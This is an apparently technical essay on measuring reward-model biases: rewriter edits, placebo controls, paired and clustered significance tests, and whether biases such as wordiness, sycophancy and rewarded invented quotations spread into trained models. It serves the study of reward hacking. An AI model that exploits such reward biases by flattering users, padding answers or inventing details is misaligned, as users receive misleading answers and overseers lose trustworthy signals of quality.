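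The correlations between rewriters are weaker evidence than they look. Each rewriter's reward change is calculated by subtracting the same original's score from the edited response's score, so an original with an unusually low score makes all three edits look like improvements. If the scores of the original and two edited responses were uncorrelated and equally variable, the two reward changes would still have a correlation of 0.5. Real edits keep most of the original text, so the shared original probably accounts for much less of the correlation than in this example. But a correlation of about 0.5 does not by itself show that the rewriters agree about the attribute.

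The average effects for individual attributes are more informative. The table gives five of them as bias strengths.

| Attribute | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Triple spaces between words | 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Vocabulary from cognitive psychology | 2.22 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| A silent version of each video idea | 3.06 | 2.01 | 0.01 |
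| Long, multi-sentence bullets | 6.37 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

The rewriters agree closely when the description specifies the exact change, but much less when it leaves them room to choose. GPT-5 mini's edits for long bullets raised the reward over six times as much as either of the other rewriters' edits, so most of that increase probably comes from how GPT-5 mini in particular made the edit. Using several rewriters helped here, because the candidates for psychology vocabulary and long bullets both failed the final test on reward.

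GPT-5 mini produced the highest of the three estimates for 12 of the 17 attributes, whereas about six would be expected if the rewriters were interchangeable. It was also the only rewriter the researchers used during the search. A search that keeps the candidates with the highest rewards under one rewriter tends to favor those where that rewriter's off-target changes happen to raise the reward. The researchers used the other two rewriters only in the validation step, which filtered the last candidates on results pooled across all three. Selection therefore probably inflated GPT-5 mini's estimates more than those of the other two.

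### Changes that all the rewriters share

For most attributes, Wang and colleagues compare the edited response with the untouched original. This is the single-rewrite design that Reber and colleagues had criticised, and comparing several rewriters only partly solves its problem. Let $\tau$ be the true effect of the attribute. The estimate from rewriter $j$ is then

$$\hat{\tau}_j = \tau + c + d_j$$

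where $c$ is the effect of off-target changes that all the rewriters make, and $d_j$ is the effect of changes specific to rewriter $j$. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, $d_j$ must differ between rewriters. Averaging the estimates also makes these specific errors smaller. But $c$ is the same in every estimate, so the rewriters can agree perfectly and all be wrong.

Added length is the most obvious shared change, and better writing is another. The original responses came from six open-weight models, five of which have 9 billion parameters or fewer. The rewriters are more capable commercial models, so any of them would probably write a new sentence more fluently than the model that wrote the rest of the response. Fein and colleagues found that rewards vary with both length and the style of particular models, so either change could affect the reward.

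The researchers have three defences: the edits are minimal, the rewriters come from three companies, and the attributes are rare in the original responses. The first is the most relevant because smaller edits leave less room for off-target changes. Some of their other results support it. When the same three rewriters changed the formatting of responses to a broad mix of prompts, the average reward fell by 2.20 for emojis, 1.02 for exclamation marks and 0.48 for affirmative openings, and hardly changed for lists (+0.02). Assuming these pairs also compare edits with originals, rewriting alone does not seem to raise the reward. However, adding an emoji is a much smaller edit than adding a sentence of advice, so these results don't rule out a reward for longer answers.

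Using models from three companies protects against $d_j$ but not against $c$. The third defence addresses a separate problem, which is whether the original actually lacks the attribute. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee they have separated the attribute from other changes.

### When the original already has the attribute

Eleven of the 17 attributes appeared in 6% or fewer of the original responses, but two were much more common. The original responses already praised vigilance as responsible scepticism in 33.1% of answers about conspiracy theories and used long bullets in 29.7% of answers about video ideas.

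Let $p$ be the share of originals with the attribute and $q$ the share of edited responses with it. If the attribute has the same effect in every response,

$$\text{measured bias strength} = (q-p)\,\tau + c$$

For praising vigilance, $q-p$ is 0.999 − 0.331, or about 0.67. For long bullets, it is 0.773 − 0.297, or about 0.48. Even if the edits had no side effects, the first measurement would be a third smaller than the true effect, and the second would be less than half of it. This error makes a real bias harder to detect but cannot create a false one.

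When the attribute's effect shrinks, side effects become relatively more important, because $c$ does not shrink with it. Suppose the true effect is 0.5 and side effects add 0.3. If no original has the attribute and every edit succeeds, the measured bias strength is 0.8, of which 38% comes from side effects. With the shares for praising vigilance, it is about 0.63, of which 47% comes from side effects.

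Praising vigilance passed the final test, with bias strengths of 0.24, 1.05 and 0.39 from the three rewriters. If their edits shared a side effect of 0.25, it would explain all of the first estimate and most of the third. The case for this bias is therefore considerably weaker than for triple spaces, although the same table lists both as confirmed. Side effects matter less for long bullets, which failed the test on reward.

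Originals that already have the attribute offer another check, which would need no new edits. The test on conspiracy theories should have about 80 of them. The edit had nothing to add to these responses, so their average reward change should be close to $c$. However, the rewriter might have repeated or strengthened the praise, which would make this estimate too high or too low.

### Placebo edits

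A placebo edit resembles the placebo in a drug trial, which looks the same as the real treatment but lacks the active ingredient. The rewriter that made the original edit makes another of the same kind and size but leaves out the suspected attribute. If the rewriter tends to correct spelling, it should do so in both versions.

When an attribute adds text, the placebo should add the same amount. The advice about distress added 13 words to the chemtrails answer, so a suitable placebo might be "If you have other questions about this subject, please feel free to ask", which also has 13 words. Subtracting one reward change from the other removes the original response from the calculation:

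$$\big[R(\text{edited}) - R(\text{original})\big] - \big[R(\text{placebo}) - R(\text{original})\big] = R(\text{edited}) - R(\text{placebo})$$

Like double rewriting, the placebo method compares two rewritten texts and needs two edits per response. But both edits start from the original response, so the method avoids the problem of a first rewrite destroying information that the second cannot restore.

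The advice to see a mental health professional raised the reward by 2.46 to 3.20, the largest average effect among the ten confirmed biases. If the neutral sentence raised it by a hypothetical 2.0, most of the effect would come from saying something more than "I can't help with that." The reward model might still have a bias, but a developer would need to describe and correct it differently.

A placebo edit may itself change the reward. In reWordBench, Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase prompts and responses, which lowered the accuracy of a conventionally trained reward model by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of task. Some other changes that should not have mattered barely affected the models' rankings but still changed their scores a lot. An analyst should therefore compare the effect of the attribute with the effect of the placebo, not with zero. Using several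 placebos is safer, because a particular phrase, such as "feel free to ask", may have its own effect on the reward.

Placebos can reveal unexpected reactions in language model judges too. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) showed judges two answers by the same language model, along with irrelevant labels. With an ordinary prompt, verdicts shifted towards the answer the label favoured by 0.18 for Llama, 0.42 for Gemma and 0.49 for Mistral, where 0 means the label had no effect. A researcher who tested only a meaningful label, such as a famous author's name, might have attributed the whole shift to the label's meaning.

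A related control is to delete ordinary text. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained reward models to value certain features more or less, then deleted one random sentence from each response to see whether the models also valued ordinary content differently. In a model trained to value headers, bold text and lists more, the penalty for losing headers and bold text rose by 0.65 standard deviations, which was the intended effect. The penalty for losing a random sentence rose too, by 0.45. They would have missed this side effect, about two thirds as large as the intended one, if they had tested only formatting.

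This team also set a threshold using the features it had not tried to change. The measured values of those features typically moved by about 0.07 standard deviations, and a deliberate formatting change counted only if it was at least three times as large. Search tools could similarly require a candidate's effect to exceed the usual effect of placebo edits.

### Edits by program

For some attributes, a program can make the edit instead of a language model. One line of code can triple every space in a text and leave the other characters alone. Wang and colleagues used language models for this edit too, and the three average effects were 1.27, 1.20 and 1.00. Perfect edits of the same response would be identical and receive the same score, so at least some of the edits must have changed the spacing incorrectly or changed something else. The errors are too small to threaten the finding, but a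 program would have avoided them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a program to delete formatting from 18,537 responses. Removing headers and bold text lowered the reward by 0.174 standard deviations, and removing list markers lowered it by 0.028. Removing both lowered it by 0.485, which is 2.4 times the sum of the separate effects. The researchers conclude that the reward model treats the two kinds of formatting as substitutes, so removing one has less effect while the other remains. An analyst who tested each kind separately would therefore underestimate how much formatting as a whole affects the reward.

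But the edits were not quite comparable. When the program removed all the formatting, it also joined the lines of each list into a paragraph, which it did not do when it removed only the list markers. Some of the additional loss may come from the missing line breaks.

Exact edits can also leave awkward text behind. The team used two stronger reward models as a standard of quality. Their average score fell by 0.313 standard deviations when headers and bold text were removed, but by only 0.216 when all formatting was removed, possibly because a half-formatted answer reads worse than a plain one. Even when a program guarantees which characters change, an analyst still has to consider how the edit affects the rest of the response.

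### Adding and removing the same attribute

Another control is to add the attribute to responses that lack it and remove it from responses that have it. Suppose that the rewriter makes some changes in both directions, such as correcting spelling, with an effect of $c$. Suppose also that it makes other changes that reverse with the direction, such as lengthening a text when it adds something and shortening it when it removes something, with an effect of $\ell$. If these effects are the same in all responses, the reward changes are

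$$\begin{aligned} \Delta_{\text{add}} &= \tau + c + \ell \\ \Delta_{\text{remove}} &= -\tau + c - \ell \end{aligned}$$

Half the difference between the two is $\tau + \ell$, so the two-way test cancels the effect of spelling corrections but not the effect of length. A placebo of matched length would also control for $\ell$, so the two controls work best together.

*RewardExplainer*, by He and colleagues, uses a two-way test. A language model first looks in both responses for the behaviour that an explanation names and marks up to five short phrases that show it. The rewriter then edits around these phrases, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Any change in the expected direction, however small, counts as a pass.

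The researchers tested GPT-4o's explanations on 300 pairs of responses, with three explanations per pair. The published pass rates for each edit and for both together determine the rates of all four outcomes. The second column shows the rates that two independent coin flips would give.

| Outcome | Coin flips | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both edits pass | 25% | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
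| Only adding passes | 25% | 10.1% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| Only removing passes | 25% | 7.9% | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| Neither passes | 25% | 46.4% | 40.9% | 42.4% |

Coin flips are a poor model of these data because far too many explanations fail both tests. The share that passes both is only 10 to 13 points above the coin-flip figure, but this is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o did poorly. Some explanations may fail both tests because the reward model penalises the behaviour, and others because the screening step found that the behaviour did not distinguish the two responses. Explanations that failed the screening probably count as failures on both tests, since all the pass rates for two of the reward models correspond to whole numbers out of 900, the total number of explanations.

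To estimate roughly how many passes are due to chance, suppose that every explanation that passed exactly one test had no effect. If explanations with no effect pass each test half the time, then on average one passes both tests for every two that pass exactly one. For Skywork, about 12% of all explanations would then have passed both tests by chance, roughly a third of the 35% that passed. For the other two reward models, about a quarter of the passes would be due to chance. Most of the passes therefore probably reflect a real effect of the edits, although any single pass could easily be luck.

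Even if the edits really do change the reward, the named behaviour may not be the cause. In one example, a user asks "Why can cattle fly?" and the proposed explanation is that the reward model favours answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response was confused about whether cattle have wings. The rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the reward rose from 0.30 to 3.03. This edit made the response more direct, but it also added the clear, correct answer that the response had lacked. The rewriter also moved the correct answer from the start of the higher-scoring response to the end, and the reward fell from 7.06 to 5.75. This second edit is closer to a test of directness alone, and its effect is only about half as large. If we check only whether the reward rises or falls, both edits count as equally good evidence.

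He and colleagues also had language models rate the edits from 1 to 10. When the rewriter worked without the marked phrases, GPT-5 mini's ratings averaged 9.4 for edits that added a behaviour and 8.0 for edits that removed one. The marked phrases raised these averages to 9.6 and 9.3, so they helped mainly with removal, which seems to be harder. Random edits scored 3.2 and 1.8. This is a weak test of the ratings, because a random edit does not add or remove the intended behaviour and would deserve a low score even if it changed nothing else important. Scoring the random edits with the reward model would have been more useful, because they could have served as placebos.

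### A real effect with the wrong description

Even a clean edit can lead to the wrong conclusion if the attribute is described too narrowly. For example, Wang and colleagues found unsourced quotations in answers about made-up events. This attribute had a bias strength between 1.10 and 1.29 for the three rewriters, and it passed the final test.

The researchers suspected that the quotation was a special case of a broader attribute, so before they saw the results of the final test, they wrote a new attribute by hand that covered specific invented details and subtly false information about the event. Its bias strength was 2.52 ± 0.51, about twice that of the quotations, and the judge preferred the version with invented details in only 15.6% of pairs. For this test, they also told the rewriters not to change whether a response refused or complied with the request, because many of the original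 responses were refusals and adding details could easily have turned them into answers.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a description found by the search may be a special case of a more general bias, or may only describe something that often accompanies the real cause. The larger bias strength fits the first possibility but does not establish it. A response with several invented details contains more false information than one with a short quotation, and probably more text. Either difference could explain why the reward rose further.

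Edits that separate the parts of the attribute would give a clearer answer. For example, in the pair about the newspaper's poll, an experimenter could compare the invented denial by Jane Doe with other additions of similar length.

| Added sentence | Named source | Quotation | Invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor-in-chief Jane Doe said, "That's false." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The newspaper never printed any correction. | No | No | Yes |
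| Editor-in-chief Jane Doe may know more. | Yes | No | No |
| I can help with other questions. | No | No | No |

The third sentence still invents a person, so it would be better to name a real organisation, such as the company that made the video game in another of the printed pairs. If the second sentence raised the reward as much as the first, and the other two did not, "invented facts" would describe the bias better than "quotations from officials". Training the reward model only to penalise unsourced quotations might then leave it rewarding false claims without quotation marks as much as before.

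## Testing whether a reward difference is real and how large it is

Even a clean edit changes the reward by different amounts in different pairs, so an analyst has to test whether the average change differs from zero and then find a way to express its size.

### The paired t-test

Let $d_i$ be the reward with the attribute minus the reward without it in pair $i$. The mean of these differences, $\bar{d}$, is the bias strength. The paired t-test divides it by its standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample mean and the true mean:

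$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. In the earlier example of 100 pairs with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.15, $t$ is 2.67, and the p-value is 0.009. That p-value is two-sided, meaning it counts differences at least this large in either direction. The one-sided test that Wang and colleagues use would halve it, which is fair as long as the analyst chose the direction before seeing the test data.

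The test works on differences because the two rewards in a pair tend to rise and fall together. If $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations of the rewards with and without the attribute, and $r$ is the correlation between them, then

$$s_d^2 = s_1^2 + s_0^2 - 2\,r\,s_1 s_0$$

Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 5 in both versions and a correlation of 0.95. The differences then have a standard deviation of 1.58, and with 100 pairs a mean difference of 0.4 gives a $t$ of 2.5. Comparing 100 responses that have the attribute with 100 unrelated ones that lack it would give a $t$ of about 0.6 for the same mean difference, and reaching 2.5 would take 2,000 responses in each group. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing for the same reason when two language models answer the same questions, and calls the gain in precision "free".

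### How many pairs a test needs

The power of a test is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size. Miller's formula for the required sample, simplified for reward differences, is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\, s_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest effect worth detecting. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level with 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. With a standard deviation of 1.5, detecting an effect of 0.4 takes 7.85 × (1.5/0.4)², or 111 pairs. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many, 442.

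(Miller's own example arrives at 969 questions. The variances and correlation it assumes actually give 727, because the calculation subtracts too little for the correlation.)

The number of pairs needed depends as much on the standard deviation as on the size of the effect, and the standard deviation varies widely between attributes. Wang and colleagues tested each of their 17 finalists on about 254 prompts, so we can calculate the standard deviations from their confidence intervals. They range from about 0.8, for GPT-5 mini's edits that add "Hope this helps!", to about 7, for Claude Haiku 4.5's edits that add a checklist for reporting bad behaviour. Detecting an effect of 0.4 would take about 32 pairs in the first case and 2,400 in the second. Testing every candidate on the same number of pairs therefore gives some a much better chance of passing than others.

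*evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for these calculations, cites a finding that standard test sets for language software are too small to reliably detect many of the effects that papers report.

### Prompts that resemble each other

The formulas so far assume that each pair is an independent draw, but Wang and colleagues' prompts are not quite independent. They used one language model to generate scenarios for each topic and another to write several prompts for each scenario. Two questions about the same senator's gold bars will probably get similar answers, and an edit will probably change those answers' rewards by similar amounts, so the second question adds less information than a question about a different scenario would.

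Clustered standard errors allow for this. If $c$ stands for a group of related pairs, Miller's formula for paired data amounts to

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_i - \bar{d})\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within one group. If the pairs in a group vary independently, positive and negative deviations partly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they deviate in the same direction, they don't cancel, and the standard error is larger. For groups of equal size $m$ with a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, it is about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$ times the ordinary standard error. With four prompts per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 1.38, so 254 pairs give about as much precision as 134 independent ones.

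Miller found that clustered standard errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times the ordinary ones on three standard tests with grouped questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. To correct for this, the paper resamples the data many times, drawing whole questions with all their paraphrases instead of single paraphrases, and measures how much the result varies.

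Edits of the same response by different rewriters also form a group, because they share an original. If the correlation of about 0.5 between Wang and colleagues' rewriters also holds within a single attribute, a test that treats the three sets of edits as independent samples would underestimate the standard error by about 30%.

### Four ways to express the size

Raw reward differences are the simplest measure and are useful within one reward model, but they cannot be compared across reward models. In the examples Reber and colleagues give, ArmoRM's scores mostly lie between 0.04 and 0.16, while FsfairX gives film reviews scores such as −7.6 and −5.6. A difference of 0.1 would be huge for ArmoRM but trivial for FsfairX.

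Reward models differ in scale, even though under the Bradley–Terry formula a difference of 1 should always mean a 73% preference. A model that trained for longer or on more consistent choices will spread its scores further apart, and some developers rescale the output afterwards. The scale also has no fixed meaning when the rewards are used to train a language model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the standard training objective, which rewards high scores but penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. Multiplying every reward by ten in that objective has the same effect as making the penalty ten times weaker.

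Cohen's d has no unit. When calculated with $s_d$, it measures how consistent the effect is, and it can rank attributes quite differently than the raw difference does. The figures below are for GPT-5 mini's edits, and the last two columns are calculated from the published intervals.

| Attribute | Mean reward difference | Standard deviation of differences | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, multi-sentence bullets | 6.37 | 6.7 | 0.95 |
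| Vocabulary from cognitive psychology | 2.22 | 3.7 | 0.60 |
| Triple spaces between words | 1.27 | 2.4 | 0.52 |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 0.96 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The closing phrase has the smallest raw effect but the largest d, because it adds nearly the same amount to every answer's reward. An edit with only one possible form tends to have a high d for this reason, even if its raw effect is small.

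The share of pairs won, which Bharadwaj and colleagues call skew, has no unit either, so they could compare it directly with the choices of human raters. But it doesn't measure how large the difference is, since an attribute that adds only 0.01 to the reward of every answer wins 100% of pairs. The share and the mean can even indicate opposite directions of bias. If an edit lowers the reward by 0.1 in nine pairs out of ten and raises it by 5 in the tenth, the mean difference is +0.41 and the share won is 10%.

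To predict how a reward difference will affect training, it is probably most relevant to compare it with the spread of rewards among a language model's own answers to one prompt, since those answers compete with each other. Suppose the rewards for a prompt's answers have a standard deviation of 4. Adding 0.4 to the reward of a middling answer moves it from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the same addition moves it to the 84th. Shapira and colleagues show that only the answers' ranking by reward matters in best-of-N selection, which draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, also scores each answer against others to the same prompt, usually after dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards. Wang and colleagues report bias strengths only in raw units,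 although they had several scored answers they could have used to calculate the spread.

### An effect in at least two of three rewriters

With three rewriters, an analyst has three p-values for each attribute. If the analyst averages the three results and tests the average, one rewriter's bad side effects could make it significant even when the other two show little effect. Requiring all three results to be significant could miss a real bias because one rewriter made poor edits.

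Wang and colleagues use a compromise called a partial conjunction test. The null hypothesis is that at most one of the three rewriters produces a real increase in reward. If the p-values in order are $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le p_{(3)}$, the combined p-value is

$$p_{\text{pc}} = 2\,p_{(2)}$$

*Admissibility in partial conjunction testing* (Wang and Owen, 2015) describes the general method, which comes from the statisticians Benjamini and Heller. It ignores the smallest p-values, one for each real effect the null hypothesis allows, and tests whether the rest show any effect. Here that means ignoring the smallest of the three p-values and doubling the smaller of the remaining two, to correct for testing both.

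To see why this works, suppose exactly one rewriter has a real effect, so the null hypothesis is true. Then $p_{(2)}$ can fall below 0.025 only if at least one of the two rewriters without an effect has a p-value below 0.025. Each has a 2.5% chance of this, so the probability that at least one does is at most 5%. If none of the three rewriters has an effect, the probability that $p_{(2)}$ falls below 0.025 is lower still.

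The argument holds even if the three tests are not independent, which matters because the rewriters edit the same responses. In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) compared this version with a more sensitive one, based on Fisher's method, that assumes independence. In each simulation, they ran 100 tests with no real effects, two thirds of them correlated. Fisher's version wrongly found at least one effect in 23.4% of simulations, compared with 4.6% for the version that allows for dependence.

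Wang and colleagues' candidate B7, vocabulary from cognitive psychology, shows what the test guards against. It came from the search on questions about the model's own consciousness.

| Rewriter | Bias strength with 95% interval | $t$ | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +2.22 ± 0.46 | 9.5 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.42 ± 0.39 | 2.1 | 0.017 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.24 ± 0.25 | 1.9 | 0.030 |

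The second-smallest p-value is about 0.017, and doubling it gives about 0.035. That would pass at the usual 0.05 level, but not at the 0.01 level that Wang and colleagues chose for the final test. They also multiply by 17, the number of candidates they tested, which brings the published figure to 0.57.

A pooled test would have accepted B7. The three bias strengths average 0.96. Even if the three sets of edits were perfectly correlated, so that the second and third added no precision, $t$ would be about 5.2 and the p-value below one in a million. Wang and colleagues did pool the rewriters in the earlier validation step, which helps explain how B7 reached the final stage.

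When an attribute must meet two conditions, however, the test can pass it even if only one rewriter's edits meet both. Wang and colleagues apply the test once to the reward and once to the judge's preferences, and a different pair of rewriters can satisfy each. On conspiracy theories, encouraging the user to gather evidence raised the reward when GPT-5 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 made the edits, but not when Grok 4.1 Fast did (−0.17). The judge disfavored GPT-5 mini's and Grok's versions but not Haiku's. Only GPT-5 mini's edits met both conditions, yet the attribute passed. The same happened on unethical requests with the attribute of describing the mistakes that get people caught. Both attributes would fail a stricter analysis that takes the larger of each rewriter's two p-values and then uses the second-smallest of those.

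### Results for the 17 finalists

Of the 17 candidates, 13 passed the test on reward, 12 passed the one on the judge's preferences, and 10 passed both. These are the 10 that passed both, with their bias strengths for the reward model Skywork-V2-8B.

| Topic | Attribute | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotes a named official without a source | 1.29 | 1.24 | 1.10 |
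| The model's consciousness | Explains technical terms in brackets | 2.16 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| The model's consciousness | Claims to keep learning from interactions | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Political opinions | Opens by promising objective, unbiased analysis | 1.16 | 1.33 | 1.32 |
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Conspiracy theories | Praises vigilance as responsible scepticism | 0.24 | 1.05 | 0.39 |
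| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional | 2.80 | 3.20 | 2.46 |
| Conspiracy theories | Encourages gathering evidence | 1.73 | 2.08 | −0.17 |
| Unethical requests | Adds a checklist for reporting the behaviour | 2.07 | 1.77 | 0.58 |
| Unethical requests | Describes mistakes that lead to discovery | 1.87 | 1.57 | 0.12 |

Three candidates passed only the reward test, including "Hope this helps!" and the silent version of each video idea. Psychology vocabulary and long bullets passed only the judge test. The remaining two, a notes section in Python code and a fake web search, failed both tests.

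A suspected bias that fails the test may still affect the reward. Because each rewriter's p-value is doubled and multiplied by 17, it must start below about 0.0003 to pass. With 254 pairs and a standard deviation of 2.4, as for triple spaces, one rewriter's test has an 80% chance of reaching that level only if the true effect is at least 0.64. The notes section had bias strengths of 0.77, 0.56 and 0.26. It may well raise the reward a little, but the test had too few pairs to establish that at such a strict threshold.

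Some of the ten attributes might not pass if the tests accounted for clustering. Wang and colleagues use ordinary t-tests, which treat all prompts as independent. If the standard errors were 1.38 times as large, as in the example of four prompts per scenario, three attributes would no longer pass on reward: praising vigilance, the reporting checklist, and the mistakes that lead to discovery. The other seven would still pass. For triple spaces, the published p-value is 5 × 10⁻¹³ even after multiplication.

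### The same edit on different prompts

Each of these results holds for one topic. Wang and colleagues also measured format preferences on two sets of prompts, 512 from a broad mixture of training datasets and 64 requests for how-to guides. Turning an answer into a list changed the reward by +0.02 ± 0.14 on the broad set and by +2.30 ± 0.28 on the how-to requests, so an analyst with only the broad set would have reported no preference for lists. Bold text changed the reward by +0.39 on the broad set and +1.04 on the how-to requests, and adding a link changed it by −0.84 and −0.10, respectively.

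Triple spaces vary even more. The researchers tested them on all 20 topics, with 240 prompts or pairs for each.

| Topic | Bias strength |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | +2.37 ± 0.24 |
| The model's consciousness | +2.31 ± 0.22 |
| Political opinions | +1.39 ± 0.31 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 ± 0.31 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 ± 0.31 |
| Interpreting dreams | −0.67 ± 0.37 |
| School mathematics | −1.42 ± 0.24 |
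| Python questions | −2.20 ± 0.25 |
| Explaining a scientific concept | −2.34 ± 0.37 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 ± 0.43 |

The effect is clearly positive on 11 topics, clearly negative on 7 and uncertain on 2. Wang and colleagues observe that the bias appears more often than not when the user is chatting and wants plain text. Extra spaces can break code, which might explain the penalty on code, but emails and scientific explanations are penalized too and are ordinary prose, so the pattern remains mostly unexplained.

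The average over the 20 topics is about 0.07. Treating all 4,800 differences as independent gives a margin of error of about ±0.08. For estimating how the reward model behaves on topics in general, though, each topic counts as a single group of related prompts, and the margin is about ±0.75. Adding more prompts on the same 20 topics would not reduce it much. The average is also close to useless here because it hides a strong preference for triple spaces in some conversations and a strong aversion in others. For example, Skywork-V2-8B favours triple spaces in political opinions, although it does not favour them in general.

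### Whether the effect reaches a trained model

Wang and colleagues warn that a language model may never learn some of the biases they found. For example, it may write triple spaces so rarely that training never reinforces them.

Shapira and colleagues' analysis makes this precise. Let $p$ be the share of a language model's answers to a prompt that have the attribute before training, and $p'$ the share afterwards. In their idealised version of training,

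$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over answers with and without the attribute, $r$ is the reward, and a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. If the attribute adds 1.2 to the reward of otherwise similar answers and $\beta$ is 1, the ratio $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{1.2}$, or 3.3. An attribute in 30% of answers then rises to 59%. One that appears in 1 of 100,000 answers rises to about 3 in 100,000, and one that never appears stays at zero. With $\beta$ at 5 the ratio is about 400, so strong optimisation can make a rare attribute noticeable, but only if training samples it in the first place.

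The averages $m_1$ and $m_0$ in the formula describe the answers the model actually writes, so they include the effects of everything that tends to accompany the attribute. If a language model made more typos in its negative film reviews, the earlier reward model that penalised only typos would train it to write positive reviews more often. Controlled edits identify what in the reward model needs correcting, but to forecast which attributes will spread, a developer also needs to compare naturally occurring answers to the same prompt with and without the attribute.

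The best evidence of effects on trained models concerns common attributes. After Zhang and colleagues planted preferences for bold text and lists, the trained models used more of both. Lamparth cites earlier work in which training greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data. Every answer has a length, so training always has variation in length to act on.

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (September 2026) tested this by adjusting the last layer of a reward model so that its score depended less on attributes such as length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. They trained two small language models with GRPO, once using the original RM-Mistral-7B and once using the edited version, and kept everything else the same. Claude Sonnet 5 then assessed the models' answers to 100 new prompts.

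| Language model | Measure | Before training | Original reward model | Edited reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Mean length in words | 274 | 331 | 285 |
| | Unnecessarily wordy | 53% | 74% | 58% |
| | Sycophantic | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mean length in words | 301 | 318 | 291 |
| | Unnecessarily wordy | 66% | 70% | 55% |
| | Sycophantic | 6% | 11% | 3% |

For Qwen3-4B, training with the original reward model made answers clearly wordier, and editing the reward model removed most of the increase. The 4-point rise for Llama-3.2-3B could easily be due to chance with 100 prompts. Training with the edited reward model left Llama less wordy than it was before training, so the edit seems to have done more than remove a preference for length. Each sycophancy figure is based on 3 to 11 answers. Liu and colleagues describe only one training run for each combination, so the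 table doesn't show how much two runs with the same reward model would differ.

Best-of-N selection gave similar results. With 16 answers from Qwen3-4B to select from, the selected answers averaged 246 words under the original reward model and 221 under the edited one. The share of wordy answers fell from 65% to 55%. Increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 256 lengthened the original model's selected answers by only 19 words. The edits covered up to four attributes at once, so neither experiment isolates the contribution of any single bias.

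Wang and colleagues did not train a language model with Skywork-V2-8B, and the ten biases they found probably differ widely in how easily they would spread through training. If 1 in 10,000 answers on political opinions had triple spaces, even a best-of-256 sample would include one only about 2.5% of the time. Praise for vigilance has some of the smallest measured effects of the ten, but it already appeared in a third of the answers about conspiracy theories, so training would have plenty of examples to reinforce.

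## Deciding whether the preference is a mistake

A significant reward difference is evidence of a mistake only if someone decides that the attribute makes an answer worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid people about $300 per feature to make this judgment. At that rate, judging 6,400 candidate features would cost about $1.9 million.

Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge instead, and counted an attribute as a bias if it raised the reward but had a judge win rate below one half. In their summary for general readers, they say they are looking for answers that seem good on the surface but are "misleading, poorly formatted, or otherwise worse for users", but their rule is less specific. They point out that the same method can find attributes that one model favors and another disfavors, even if neither model is better. The rule detects a disagreement between the reward model and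 Claude, and calling that disagreement the reward model's mistake means trusting Claude more on that attribute.

### Why requiring both tests needs no extra correction

Both tests must be significant here, so neither needs a stricter threshold than it would have alone. A stricter threshold is needed when either result would be enough, because there are then two opportunities for a false finding. Requiring both results makes this an intersection–union test, a design that *Familial inference* (2022) credits to Berger in 1982. The claim under test is the intersection of two parts, that the reward model favours the attribute *and* that the judge disfavours it. The null hypothesis is a union because it holds if the first part is false, the second part is false, or both are.

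Suppose the judge is really indifferent to an attribute. The attribute can then pass only if the judge test gives a false positive, which happens at most 1% of the time at the 0.01 level. Adding a second requirement cannot make this more likely:

$$P(\text{both significant}) \le P(\text{judge test significant}) \le 0.01$$

The same argument works if the reward effect is the one that doesn't exist. As *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains, the researcher has only one opportunity to reject the null hypothesis wrongly. The two tests can use the same edited responses because they don't have to be independent. The combined p-value is the larger of the two. For opening with a promise of objective analysis, the published p-values are 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ for reward and 0.0002 for the judge, so the combined p-value is 0.0002.

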